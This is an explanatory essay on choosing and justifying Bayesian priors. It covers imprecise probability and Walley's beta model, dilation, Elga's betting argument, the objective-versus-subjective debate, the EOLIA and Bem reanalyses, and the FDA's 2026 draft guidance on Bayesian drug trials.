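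In a response to this note, Mosegaard and Curtis (2026) accept that the modern theory of conditional probability removes the mathematical contradiction. They object that it does so by making the answer depend on a mathematical choice, whereas physical facts do not. They imagine meteorites that strike a planet evenly all over, some of which are known to land on a certain great circle. If the circle is treated as a line of longitude, half of the impacts on it should lie within 30 degrees of the equator, because the strip between two neighbouring lines of longitude is widest there. If it is treated as one of a set of parallel circles, only a third should. They hold that the physical answer must be a third.

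In October 2026 Yan and colleagues replied that how the information arrived determines the answer. Learning which line of longitude the meteorites will hit is different from learning whether they will hit one particular circle. They also corrected an error they had made about an appendix in the original paper, which did not change their conclusion.

Yan and colleagues have the stronger argument. Real instruments report values to a limited number of digits, so each reading is an event with positive probability, and the paradox cannot arise for such events. The meteorite example seems to need a further physical assumption, that the family's orbits spread its impacts evenly along the circle. The criticism shows only that an equation by itself is incomplete information, as "we know nothing else" was for the factory's cubes.

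### What coherence excludes

Ramsey compared the laws of probability to formal logic, which can be used to check whether conclusions are consistent with premises but not to judge the premises themselves. He thought a person could start with any expectations that obeyed these laws, and that it was meaningless to ask which of them were logically justified. He even doubted that consistency is always best, since it may be better to be inconsistent and sometimes right than consistent and never right.

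For that reason he wanted a second standard, that beliefs should agree with the facts as well as with one another. His example was a person who, on seeing a yellow toadstool, always forms the same degree of belief that it is unwholesome. The best degree of belief for that habit is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Matching belief to this proportion is called calibration.

Suppose that nine in ten yellow toadstools are poisonous, and that somebody has a credence of 0.99 that any given one is safe and 0.01 that it is not. The two credences add up to 1, so no bookmaker can sell this person a set of tickets that loses money in every case. If the person also plans to conditionalize, Lewis's strategy fails too. But anyone who has counted toadstools can still expect to win money from them, and they can be coherent without realizing that a given toadstool is probably poisonous.

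## Using a set of priors instead of one

The betting and accuracy arguments for coherence assume that each belief has a single number. Suppose a hospital has no reason to prefer the optimist's prior of 0.5 for the new drug to the sceptic's 0.01. If it picked any single number in that range, it would claim to know more than it does. It could instead keep every prior from 0.01 to 0.5, update each by Bayes' theorem, and report the range of results. After one recovery the range is 0.09 to 0.91. After three recoveries in a row it is 0.91 to 0.999, so anyone whose prior was in the original range should think that the drug probably works.

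### Reasons for keeping several priors

The philosopher Isaac Levi, the statistician Peter Walley and robust Bayesians such as Berger all use this calculation, but for different reasons. Levi held that thin evidence can make any exact credence "unwarranted and arbitrary", however carefully a person thinks. Robust Bayesians assume there is a correct prior that nobody can state exactly, so they include every plausible candidate. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, does not assume that any prior in the set is plausible. He chooses the set so that conclusions drawn from it will rarely mislead. The general approach is called imprecise probability.

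The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a gamble in 1961 that illustrates why someone might use a set of priors. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. For the same prize, many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the reverse, so no single prior fits both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the choices with a set of priors that all give red 1/3 but give blue anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone who dislikes unknown odds can then reasonably prefer the bets with known ones. Other writers think people make these choices because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage.

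### Walley's beta model

For a recovery rate, Walley fixes the number of patients that the prior counts as, s, and lets its mean vary freely. If s is 2, the set contains every Beta(a,b) prior with a + b = 2. Before any data, the estimated recovery rate can be anything between 0 and 1. After k recoveries in n patients, the estimates run from

k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s)

After four recoveries in five patients, the range is 4/7 to 6/7, or 0.57 to 0.86. After 400 recoveries in 500 patients, it is 0.797 to 0.801.

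The width of the range is s/(n + s), which is 0.29 for the five patients and 0.004 for the 500. This is also the weight of the prior mean in the posterior estimate, so it measures how much of the estimate comes from the prior. The range after five patients contains the estimates of 0.71, 0.75 and 0.80 from the uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors. The conclusion that more than half of patients recover is fairly robust, since its probability is between 0.66 and 0.98.

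The range can also distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence. Bernard (2006) points out in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* that the usual default priors give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss whether the coin has never been tossed or has landed heads 100 times in 200. Walley's set gives a range of 0 to 1 in the first case and 0.495 to 0.505 in the second.

Walley (1996) extended the model to any number of outcomes, partly to avoid a problem with the principle of indifference, whose answers depend on how the outcomes are listed. Suppose six draws from a bag of unknown contents produce one red marble. A flat prior gives red a probability of 2/8 on the next draw if the list of colours is "red" and "other", 2/9 if it is "red", "blue" and "green", and 2/16 if it has ten colours. With s at 2, Walley's model gives a range of 1/8 to 3/8 for every list. Similarly, the prior probability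 of life near Sirius is 0 to 1 whether or not the list of possibilities includes planets. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) reports that Walley proved 0 to 1 is the only answer that treats all outcomes alike and doesn't depend on the list.

The model also narrows the dispute over stopping plans. For 9 heads in 12 tosses, a frequentist's p-value was 0.073 under one plan and 0.033 under the other. With s at 1, the probability that the coin does not favour heads ranges from 0.019 to 0.073, which includes both p-values. Bernard shows that this holds for such tests in general, and that the range also contains the probabilities given by the usual default priors.

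Walley proved that with a large enough set of priors, a 95 per cent interval contains the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever that value is, so the method is calibrated in a cautious sense while still obeying the likelihood principle. But his general method needs an enormous set, in which each prior puts slightly less than half its weight on one fixed distribution and can put the rest anywhere. Walley concedes that the resulting conclusions have low power, meaning they often miss real effects.

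### What remains of Cox's rules

Using a set of priors gives up R1, the requirement that every belief have a single number, so a person cannot always rank two statements by plausibility. Each prior in the set is an ordinary probability distribution, so it satisfies the product rule, the sum rule and Bayes' theorem. A person is safe from a Dutch book if they buy bets only at prices below the set's range of probabilities and sell them only at prices above it. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes work in which Larry Wasserman noted that Shafer's belief functions, which also break R1, can help to build such a set.

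Only some of the rules of probability carry over to the ranges. The range for a statement fixes the range for its denial. If the probability that the next patient recovers runs from 0.57 to 0.86, the probability that the patient fails to recover runs from 0.14 to 0.43. But the range for "A and B" does not follow from the ranges for B and for A given B. Suppose a set has two priors, one giving B 0.2 and A given B 0.8, and the other giving B 0.8 and A given B 0.2. Both give "A and B" a probability of 0.16. If the first prior instead gives 0.2 to both B and A given B, and the second gives 0.8 to both, the two ranges are unchanged, but "A and B" now runs from 0.04 to 0.64. Further reasoning therefore requires the whole set, because the ranges don't show which probabilities come from the same prior.

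### Sets that never learn

If a set contains every possible prior, evidence never narrows its range of posterior probabilities, even though such a set seems a natural choice for someone who knows nothing. Suppose the hospital allows any probability from 0 to 1 that the drug works. One recovery multiplies the odds by 10, so a prior of 1/11 becomes 0.5. After three recoveries, a prior of 1/1001 becomes 0.5. However many patients recover, the set contains a prior that leads to each posterior probability from 0 to 1, so the range stays the same. Bernard writes "You never learn anything!" about Walley's model when s grows without limit.

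Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, a state he thought too trivial to be useful in practice. His beta model avoids the problem by fixing s, which excludes priors that would outweigh any amount of data. The model still starts with a probability range of 0 to 1 for the next patient.

Piatti and colleagues found that this solution can fail when observations are even slightly unreliable. Suppose a clinic misrecords one patient in a hundred, and its records show four recoveries in five. If nobody ever recovers, all four must be errors, and the data are about eight million times less probable than under the best-fitting recovery rate. But Walley's set includes priors that put almost all their probability on a recovery rate of practically zero. If a prior gives odds of a billion to one in favour of such a rate, the odds are still more than 100 to 1 after the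 data. The set includes ever more extreme priors, without limit, so the estimate again runs from 0 to 1. With perfect records, a single recovery would rule out a rate of practically zero. Since most real observations involve some error, Piatti and colleagues doubt that anyone can start from near-ignorance in real applications.

Philosophers call the problem belief inertia and disagree about how far it extends. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that it is quite general for people who include every credence compatible with their evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of sets avoids it. One remedy is to drop priors that made the observed data extremely improbable. This would remove the clinic's stubborn priors, but someone has to choose the cutoff. Dropping priors also changes the updating rule, which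 is less settled for sets than for single priors. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) holds that no single operation deserves to be called "the" update.

### Evidence that widens the range

With a set of priors, new evidence can make a conclusion less precise, whatever that evidence turns out to be. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, which statisticians call dilation.

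Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup. A man looks at it and announces the result. He either always tells the truth or always lies, and the listener's priors that he is truthful range from 0.1 to 0.9. Before he speaks, every prior in the set gives heads a probability of 0.5. If he says "heads", the coin shows heads only if he is truthful, so the probability of heads now ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If he says "tails", the coin shows heads only if he is lying, so the range is the same. The listener therefore knows before the announcement that the probability of heads will go from exactly 0.5 to this wide range.

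The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that this is a sign of bad reasoning. He thought that if a person knows their credence will be 0.1 to 0.9 whatever they hear, it should be 0.1 to 0.9 already. But no single prior in the set behaves oddly. The prior that assigns 0.9 to the man being truthful assigns 0.9 to heads after he says "heads" and 0.1 after he says "tails", which average to its original 0.5. Similarly, ten people with different opinions of the man would agree about the coin before he spoke and disagree afterwards, and none of them would have made a mistake. The final range is the same after either announcement, but the sets of updated priors differ, because the priors that favour heads after one announcement favour tails after the other.

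This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but dilation still has a drawback. Ramsey, and later the statistician I. J. Good, proved that for someone with a single prior, free information is always worth having before a decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with this result. Dilation also means that a narrow range does not always reflect a lot of evidence. The coin's probability was exactly 0.5 because of its symmetry, and the announcement made it depend on an opinion about the man.

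### Elga's two bets

A range of probabilities may not settle a decision. After one recovery, the drug's probability of working is between 0.09 and 0.91, so the hospital should buy it under some priors in the set and reject it under others. Defenders of using a set regard this as an honest description of the hospital's situation. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that using a range leads to irrational choices and that a perfectly rational person would always have exact credences.

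In his example, a person's credence in rain tomorrow ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. A bookmaker announces that he will offer two bets in succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Anyone with a single credence will take at least one, because A is favourable below 0.6 and B is favourable above 0.4. For the person with the range, the expected gain is between −$5 and $12.50 on A and between −$7.50 and $10 on B. If a bet is optional whenever some priors in the set make it favourable and others make it unfavourable, this person may refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5.

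Elga considers stricter rules and rejects them too. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, 0.45. This rule makes a ticket that pays $100 if it rains worth exactly $45, but a person who thinks the evidence too thin for an exact credence should also think it too thin for an exact price. Another rule requires anyone who has refused A to accept B. Elga objects that a person who has refused A and a person who was never offered it face the same choice about B, with the same beliefs and the same possible gains, so the same choices must be rational for both.

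Elga later accepted that one rule escapes his argument, a point he credits to Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich in Elga (2012), *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. The rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected gain is highest. A person following it can see that if they refused A, they would also refuse B and end with nothing. They can also see that if they accepted A, they would accept B, because that turns a possible loss into a certain $5. They therefore accept both bets.

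A drawback of this rule is that it sometimes makes people pay to avoid information. In the example of the coin under the cup, suppose the listener can buy a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if the coin shows heads. Before the man speaks, the expected gain is $10. After he speaks, the lowest expected gain is −$30 whatever he says, so the listener would refuse the ticket. A listener who foresees this would pay up to $10 not to hear him.

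Other defenders question whether refusing both bets is irrational. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that a person with a range can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that a rule permitting someone to refuse both bets is not necessarily a bad one. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, instead defends a rule that forbids refusing both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that similar puzzles arise whenever people cannot rank two goods, such as two careers, and that few would conclude that all goods must be rankable.

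Elga's argument shows that a set of priors needs a separate decision rule, and that every rule proposed so far has some unattractive result. The argument is weaker against a statistician who only reports a range, because readers can decide using their own credences and see from the range whether the choice of prior could change their decision.

### Choosing the limits of the set

Someone also has to choose the limits of the set. The table gives the range of estimated recovery rates in Walley's model for three values of s.

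| s | 4 of 5 recover | 400 of 500 recover | None of 5 recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.798 to 0.800 | 0 to 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.57 to 0.86 | 0.797 to 0.801 | 0 to 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.27 to 0.93 | 0.784 to 0.804 | 0 to 0.67 |

Bernard recommends setting s to 1 or 2, because the set should be large enough to include the usual default priors and small enough to allow quick learning. These aims are sensible but do not follow from the evidence about any particular treatment. After four recoveries in five, a doctor with the Beta(2,8) prior has an estimate of 0.40, which is outside the range for s = 2 but inside the range for s = 10.

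The right value of s may also depend on the problem. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) deals with rare events in which a single cause disables several components at once. It concludes that with s at 2 the model learns too fast when nobody has yet observed a failure of some type. It recommends letting s vary as well, which also helps when the data contradict the prior.

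Suppose doctors expect a recovery rate between 0.2 and 0.4, and give their priors the weight of anywhere from 2 to 10 patients. If three of ten patients recover, as expected, the estimates run from 0.25 to 0.35. If eight of ten recover, they run from 0.50 to 0.73, a range more than twice as wide. If every prior had the weight of 10 patients, the range would be 0.10 wide in both cases, so its width would not show that the second result conflicts with the priors.

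Critics can fairly say that a set replaces one arbitrary number with two. If the evidence cannot justify an exact 0.5, it probably cannot justify an exact lower limit of 0.01 either. Some philosophers therefore suggest making the limits vague. A set is still useful in practice because people can agree on it without agreeing on a prior. The optimist and the sceptic can both accept the hospital's set, because it includes both their priors. But it excludes the prior of the colleague who began at odds of one to a million and still doubts the drug after three recoveries. To answer that colleague, the hospital has to explain why it left such priors out.

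## How researchers justify and test a chosen prior

A hospital that leaves out priors below one in a hundred should justify that choice to a sceptical colleague, and a researcher who uses a single prior should do the same. Cox's requirements do not justify either choice, and the formal rules for choosing a prior can give different answers. Statisticians have therefore had to decide how much personal judgement to allow and how to let other people check it.

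### The debate of 2006

In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published articles by James Berger in favour of objective Bayesian methods and Michael Goldstein in favour of subjective ones, with comments by other Bayesians. In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, an early draft of his article, Berger (2004) accepted that no data analysis is truly objective, but defended the label mainly on practical and sociological grounds. He argued that scientists come to statistics largely because they want objective validation of their work, and that many refuse Bayesian methods if they think these require personal opinions. He expected regulators to feel the same way about drug trials, since most of the scientists with opinions about a new drug work for the company that makes it.

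Berger claimed less than Jaynes had. He thought nobody could attain a single, fully coherent objective method for learning from data. He hoped to find the best default prior for each well-defined problem, and for most tests he would settle for a convention the profession agreed on.

In *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, Goldstein argued that the subjective approach is the only feasible one for many important practical problems. He discusses models of physical systems and the testing of equipment that must almost never fail. Such equipment produces hardly any failures to count, so testers must rely heavily on engineers' judgement. However, in his reply to the comments, *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics* (2006), Goldstein acknowledged that default priors have practical advantages for statisticians whose job is already hard.

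Fienberg (2006), in *Does it make sense to be an "objective Bayesian"?*, thought that only one of the two positions deserved to be called a school of thought, and he called the search for the objective prior "fruitless". Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, held that all Bayesian work is subjective and should aim at both coherence and calibration. In his view, spread-out default priors sometimes but not always help with calibration.

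Objective and subjective Bayesians differed less in practice than in principle. Kadane (2006), in *Is "Objective Bayesian Analysis" objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, noted that Berger himself called subjective analysis "indispensable". Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, thought that Berger and Goldstein would very probably reach similar conclusions from the same data. This is likely when data are plentiful, but with five patients or an untested machine, the conclusion can still depend on whether the prior comes from a convention or an expert's opinion.

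### Judgement in models, thresholds and stopping plans

Bayesians often reply to the charge of subjectivity that every statistical analysis depends on somebody's choices. Berger thought the choice of model typically affects the answer much more than the choice of prior. Suppose five measurements of a length are 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 15.2, and we estimate the length without a prior by taking the value that best fits the data. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that value is the average, 11.0. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which allows for occasional large errors, it is the middle value, 10.0.

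Frequentists also choose a significance level and a stopping plan, and changing only the stopping plan moved the p-value for nine heads in twelve tosses from 0.073 to 0.033. Sprenger argues from such cases that the usual complaints about subjective Bayesian methods apply equally to significance tests, and that a subjective prior makes scientific reasoning more transparent because readers can see the assumption and dispute it. In a comment under a 2026 blog post by Witold Więcek, a statistician who works on policy, Andrew Gelman complained that people call the prior a "state of belief" and treat the data model "as if it's been handed down from the heavens".

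The reply works against critics who reject priors because they involve judgement but choose their own models by judgement. It doesn't show that a particular prior is harmless, and priors differ from the other choices in two ways. First, models are easier to test. Five hundred measurements would show whether large errors are common, but a trial of one drug reveals little about the range of effects that similar drugs have. Berger mentions this as one reason statisticians usually leave models out of the dispute, though he doubts that it is sufficient. Second, a whole field shares its significance level, so a company can't choose a threshold of 20 per cent for its own product, but it needs a new prior for each drug.

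In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2017), Gelman and the statistician Christian Hennig proposed replacing the word "objective" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjective" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. They count openness to criticism as part of impartiality. Unlike "objective" and "subjective", these aims are compatible. For example, a doctor who bases her prior on ten earlier patients and publishes their records relies on her own context but also lets others check her choice.

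Stating a prior openly helps people see where they disagree, if the researcher states it early enough and tests it. It does not make them agree, and a bad prior still gives a bad posterior even when it is openly stated.

### Stating a prior and asking experts for one

Researchers should choose a prior before they see the data, because Bayes' theorem assumes that the data enter the calculation once. Suppose four of five patients recover, and an analyst then picks the prior Beta(4,1) because it fits. The posterior is Beta(8,2), as if eight of ten patients had recovered. This posterior gives a probability of 0.98 that the drug cures more than half of patients, compared with 0.89 under a flat prior.

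Berger warned against several versions of this practice, including centring the prior on the data and spreading it a little wider, or adjusting its settings until the answer "looks nice". He also criticised rescaling an unknown quantity to lie between 0 and 1 and then using a flat prior on the new scale. Choosing the scale amounts to choosing the prior, but readers may not notice the choice.

When the prior should express expert knowledge, statisticians elicit it by asking for a few judgements that an expert can make and finding a distribution that matches them. Suppose a specialist thinks a recovery rate is about as likely to be above 0.3 as below it, and that it has about a 6 per cent chance of exceeding 0.5. A Beta(5,11) distribution fits both judgements. The statistician can then tell her that using this prior means claiming as much knowledge as she would have from observing 16 patients,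 and ask whether she agrees with that.

Berger helped elicit priors from engineers for a study of vehicle fuel economy with roughly 3,000 unknown quantities. The engineers knew some statistics and received extensive training, but they were far too confident, and one engineer's prior rarely overlapped with another's. Some were confused about what a positive correlation meant. The team used the engineers' opinions only for quantities on which it had no data and gave default priors to the rest, including the most politically contentious ones.

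An expert supplies only a few features of a distribution, and the statistician fills in the rest, often with a convenient shape. Berger therefore advises running the analysis again with a default prior. If the answers differ substantially, the researcher should find out whether the difference comes from the expert's firm beliefs or from the convenient shape.

### The EOLIA trial under four priors

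Ewan Goligher and colleagues showed in 2018 how to report several priors for one trial. The trial, EOLIA, tested ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on 249 patients with very severe lung failure. Of those assigned to early ECMO, 35 per cent died within 60 days, compared with 46 per cent of those on ordinary ventilation. The p-value was 0.09, so by the usual standard the trial had not shown a benefit.

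Goligher and colleagues re-analysed the deaths with different priors for the relative risk, the death rate with ECMO divided by the death rate without it. The strongly sceptical prior was equivalent to an earlier trial of 264 patients that found no difference, and the moderately enthusiastic prior was equivalent to one of the same size that found a relative risk of 0.78. They based another prior on published studies.

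| Prior | Estimated relative risk | Probability that ECMO reduces deaths | Probability that it saves at least 2 in 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally informative | 0.78 | 96% | 92% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 0.78 | 99% | 97% |
| Strongly sceptical | 0.88 | 88% | 78% |
| Based on earlier studies | 0.71 | 99% | 98% |

A benefit is likely under every prior in the table, even one that carries the weight of slightly more patients than the trial had. By a rough calculation, a prior centred on no effect would need the weight of about 1,200 patients to bring the probability of any benefit down to 75 per cent. Readers who doubt ECMO can ask whether their doubts rest on that much evidence. The size of the benefit is less certain, since the estimated reduction in the risk of death ranges from 12 to 29 per cent.

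The researchers chose these priors after the trial's results were known. Publishing a sceptical prior beside an enthusiastic one reduces the worry that they picked a favourable one, but does not remove it. Doctors also gave ECMO as a rescue treatment to 28 per cent of the comparison group, which probably hid some of the machine's benefit. Correcting for this would require changing the model of the data rather than the prior.

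### Two analyses of Bem's precognition experiments

One team reported several priors in the EOLIA analysis. When the psychologist Daryl Bem published evidence for precognition in 2011, he and his critics each reported a different prior and reached opposite conclusions.

Bem ran nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In one, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and a computer chose the position at random only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Eight of the nine experiments gave significant results, with an average effect of about 0.2 standard deviations.

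Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues re-analysed the precognition experiments with a default prior for the effect size. Of ten tests, one gave a Bayes factor above 3 for precognition, three gave a Bayes factor above 3 against it, and six were inconclusive. They concluded that the data did not support precognition.

Bem and the statisticians Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson replied that this prior was unrealistic because it gave a probability of 0.57 to effects larger than 0.8 standard deviations in either direction, which are rare in psychology. They used a normal prior with 90 per cent of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5, and calculated a combined Bayes factor of about 13,700 to 1 in favour of precognition. For the curtain experiment alone, the Bayes factor is about 1.6 with the critics' prior and about 5 with one like Bem's.

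Bem's side had the better argument about the size of the effect, since anyone who believed in precognition would expect it to be small. But a Bayes factor of 13,700 would only move someone who starts at a billion to one against precognition to about 73,000 to one against. The Bayes factor is also valid only if the reported tests were the ones Bem had planned, and Wagenmakers and colleagues suspected that he had mixed exploration of the data with confirmation. If so, the likelihood is wrong, and changing the prior for the effect size cannot correct it.

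Neither side had published its prior before the experiments, so each could suspect the other of choosing a prior to suit its view. New data were more useful than further argument about priors. In 2012 Jeff Galak and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in seven studies with 3,289 participants and found no effect.

Other questions have no such test. In 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published a model that estimates the probability of consciousness in humans, chickens and AI systems, along with tests of how the results change under other assumptions. The model starts each probability at 1/6. Starting at 1/2 instead would multiply every system's final odds by five, so the prior affects comparisons between systems less than it affects the individual probabilities.

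### The US drug regulator's draft guidance

Berger's prediction that regulators would avoid personal priors held for some time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices in 2010 but none on drugs, as Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance for drugs, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The draft covers trials in which a Bayesian calculation supports the main conclusion about whether a drug works.

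Companies would usually state the rule for success in the form

Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability the trial has to reach. For instance, a company might have to show a probability above 0.975 that the drug does better than a placebo. Companies should state the prior and this rule in the trial's protocol, and send the FDA the reasoning behind both before the trial begins.

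The FDA treats three kinds of prior differently. Minimally informative priors express general uncertainty, and companies often use them when there is no relevant earlier evidence. The agency does not favor any one method of building them. It warns that such a prior can put weight on values known to be unlikely. It also warns that a prior that looks neutral on one scale may not be neutral on another, as with the factory's cubes.

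Sceptical priors express doubt that a drug has a very large effect. The FDA suggests that companies consider one when several closely related drugs have failed, or when a new drug can offer only a small improvement on an existing one. A sceptical prior can also guard against stopping a trial too early because of a lucky run of results. The agency acknowledges that drug developers have not usually used sceptical priors.

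The FDA requires the most justification for priors that borrow results from earlier studies. A company must explain why it cannot reasonably manage without borrowing and why the old results are relevant to the new patients. It must set its criteria for including studies before searching for them, list the studies it excluded, and include evidence that suggests the drug doesn't work. These requirements are meant to prevent a company from building its prior from its most favourable studies. The FDA's draft cites Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent bowel infection that the agency approved in 2022. Its main trial used a Bayesian model to add data from an earlier, smaller trial.

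### Borrowing from adults in a trial on children

The FDA warns that results from adults, if given full weight, can overwhelm those from a small trial on children. Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 adults recovered on a drug, and 40 per cent of children recover on the existing treatment. A company gives the drug to 20 children and will claim success if the probability that children's recovery rate on the drug exceeds 40 per cent is above 0.975.

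A power prior gives the earlier data a fixed fraction of their full weight. With a fraction of 0.2, each adult counts one-fifth as much as each child. A mixture prior instead splits the weight between a prior based on the adults and a flat prior, and the children's results then shift that split. The mixture in the table starts with half on each.

| Use of the adult results | Probability that the rate exceeds 0.4 if 6 of 20 children recover | Fewest recoveries that count as success | Chance of success if the true rate is 0.4 | Chance of success if the true rate is 0.6 |
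|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (flat prior) | 0.20 | 13 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Power prior, factor 0.2 | 0.75 | 11 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 0.32 | 11 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Full weight | above 0.999 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the adult results counted at full weight, the trial would succeed even if no child recovered, so there would be no point in running it. The power prior and the mixture both raise the chance of detecting a drug that works as well in children as in adults from 0.42 to 0.76. They differ when the children do badly. If only six recover, the mixture's weight on the adult results falls from 0.50 to 0.15. If 12 recover, the same proportion as among the adults, it rises to 0.78. The FDA notes that methods like the mixture protect against misleading earlier data but require the company to justify more settings, such as the starting weight of 0.50.

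A poor fit between the prior and the results is called prior-data conflict. To check for it, a statistician calculates how surprising the results would be if the prior were right. Under the full-weight prior, the chance that six or fewer of the 20 children recover is about 1 per cent, which is a clear warning. The check does not show whether the drug works differently in children or the sample was unlucky. Companies should simulate such conflicts when they design a trial, including the case in which the drug has no effect in the new patients.

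The table's fourth column is the type I error rate, the chance that a trial of a useless drug succeeds. In ordinary drug trials the FDA almost always limits it to 0.025. The FDA may ask for the same limit in Bayesian trials with minimally informative priors, but it advises against using the rate to measure how much a trial borrows. The rate is calculated on the assumption that the drug does nothing, whereas a company that borrows favourable results assumes they are relevant.

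Instead, companies can simulate many trials, draw each drug's true effect from a "design prior", and count what share of the successful trials involve a drug that works. Suppose half of such drugs leave the children's recovery rate at 0.4 and the other half raise it to 0.6. With the power prior, 86 per cent of successful trials would then involve a drug that works. If nine drugs in ten worked, 98 per cent would. This test of a prior depends on a second prior, which is why the FDA asks companies to try several, including pessimistic ones. A regulator would do well to check the type I error rate too, since an ineffective drug has a 0.13 chance of passing if the adult results turn out to be irrelevant to children.

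### Responses to the draft

Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026), in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, approve of the FDA's description of the prior as pre-study information rather than subjective belief. They propose that researchers state the prior clearly and that readers be able to judge its influence on the result. They also want statisticians to check both the prior and the data model once the results arrive, and to revise either if necessary. Revising the prior needs care, because an analyst who changes it to fit the data is close to counting the data twice. Publishing the original analysis beside the revised one would limit this problem.

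Gelman and colleagues also support dropping the limit on type I errors when there is substantial earlier evidence. They argue that if this evidence already suggests a drug works, the error rate for a drug with no effect is not a meaningful standard. Gelman recommends centring a sceptical prior on zero, which treats most effects as small, rather than on a negative value, which treats the drug as probably harmful.

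Scott Evans and colleagues were warier in a comment in the same medical journal. They fear that analyses will become less objective if companies bring their own priors, and that conclusions will rest on assumptions nobody can verify. Gelman agrees with them that researchers who publish a result with an informative prior should also publish one with a minimally informative prior, or a non-Bayesian estimate. But he replies that learning from noisy or biased data requires extra assumptions, and that the Bayesian calculation makes little difference in a large, clean trial.

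The dispute over the word "belief" continued in the discussion of the draft. The FDA gives the example of a trial that ends with a 0.98 probability that a drug works, which leaves a 0.02 probability that it doesn't. In a comment under Więcek's post, Deborah Mayo suggested that the FDA call this 0.02 a state of belief and not a chance. She has a point, because the 0.02 is a frequency only if the prior matches the range of such drugs' actual effects.

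The biostatistician Frank Harrell welcomed the draft, which he reads as allowing Bayesian methods in any kind of trial (*Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance*, 2026). Industry groups were less sure. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*, reports that they asked the agency to say explicitly that the methods are not mainly for children's medicines and rare diseases. They also complained that the paperwork could discourage companies from using Bayesian methods, even with minimally informative priors. The American Academy of Pediatrics wanted companies to distinguish between age groups, because adult results may apply to a teenager but not to an infant.

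These comments concerned draft guidance, which had not been finalized by March 2026. The FDA marked it "Not for implementation" on its web page when it released it. The agency is not bound by the draft's recommendations and can change them in a final version. The European Union's medicines agency has only begun to work out its position and plans to finish a paper on the subject in June 2028.

One reader of Gelman's post thought the argument about subjectivity missed the real problem, which is that a company with a financial interest chooses the prior. He wanted the regulator to set the prior instead. Gelman replied that companies already choose the data model and the effect size they plan for, and that they may choose the prior too if they have to justify it. The FDA's draft takes the same approach. Requiring a justification protects least when there are few earlier studies, because reviewers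 then have little evidence for judging the company's choice.
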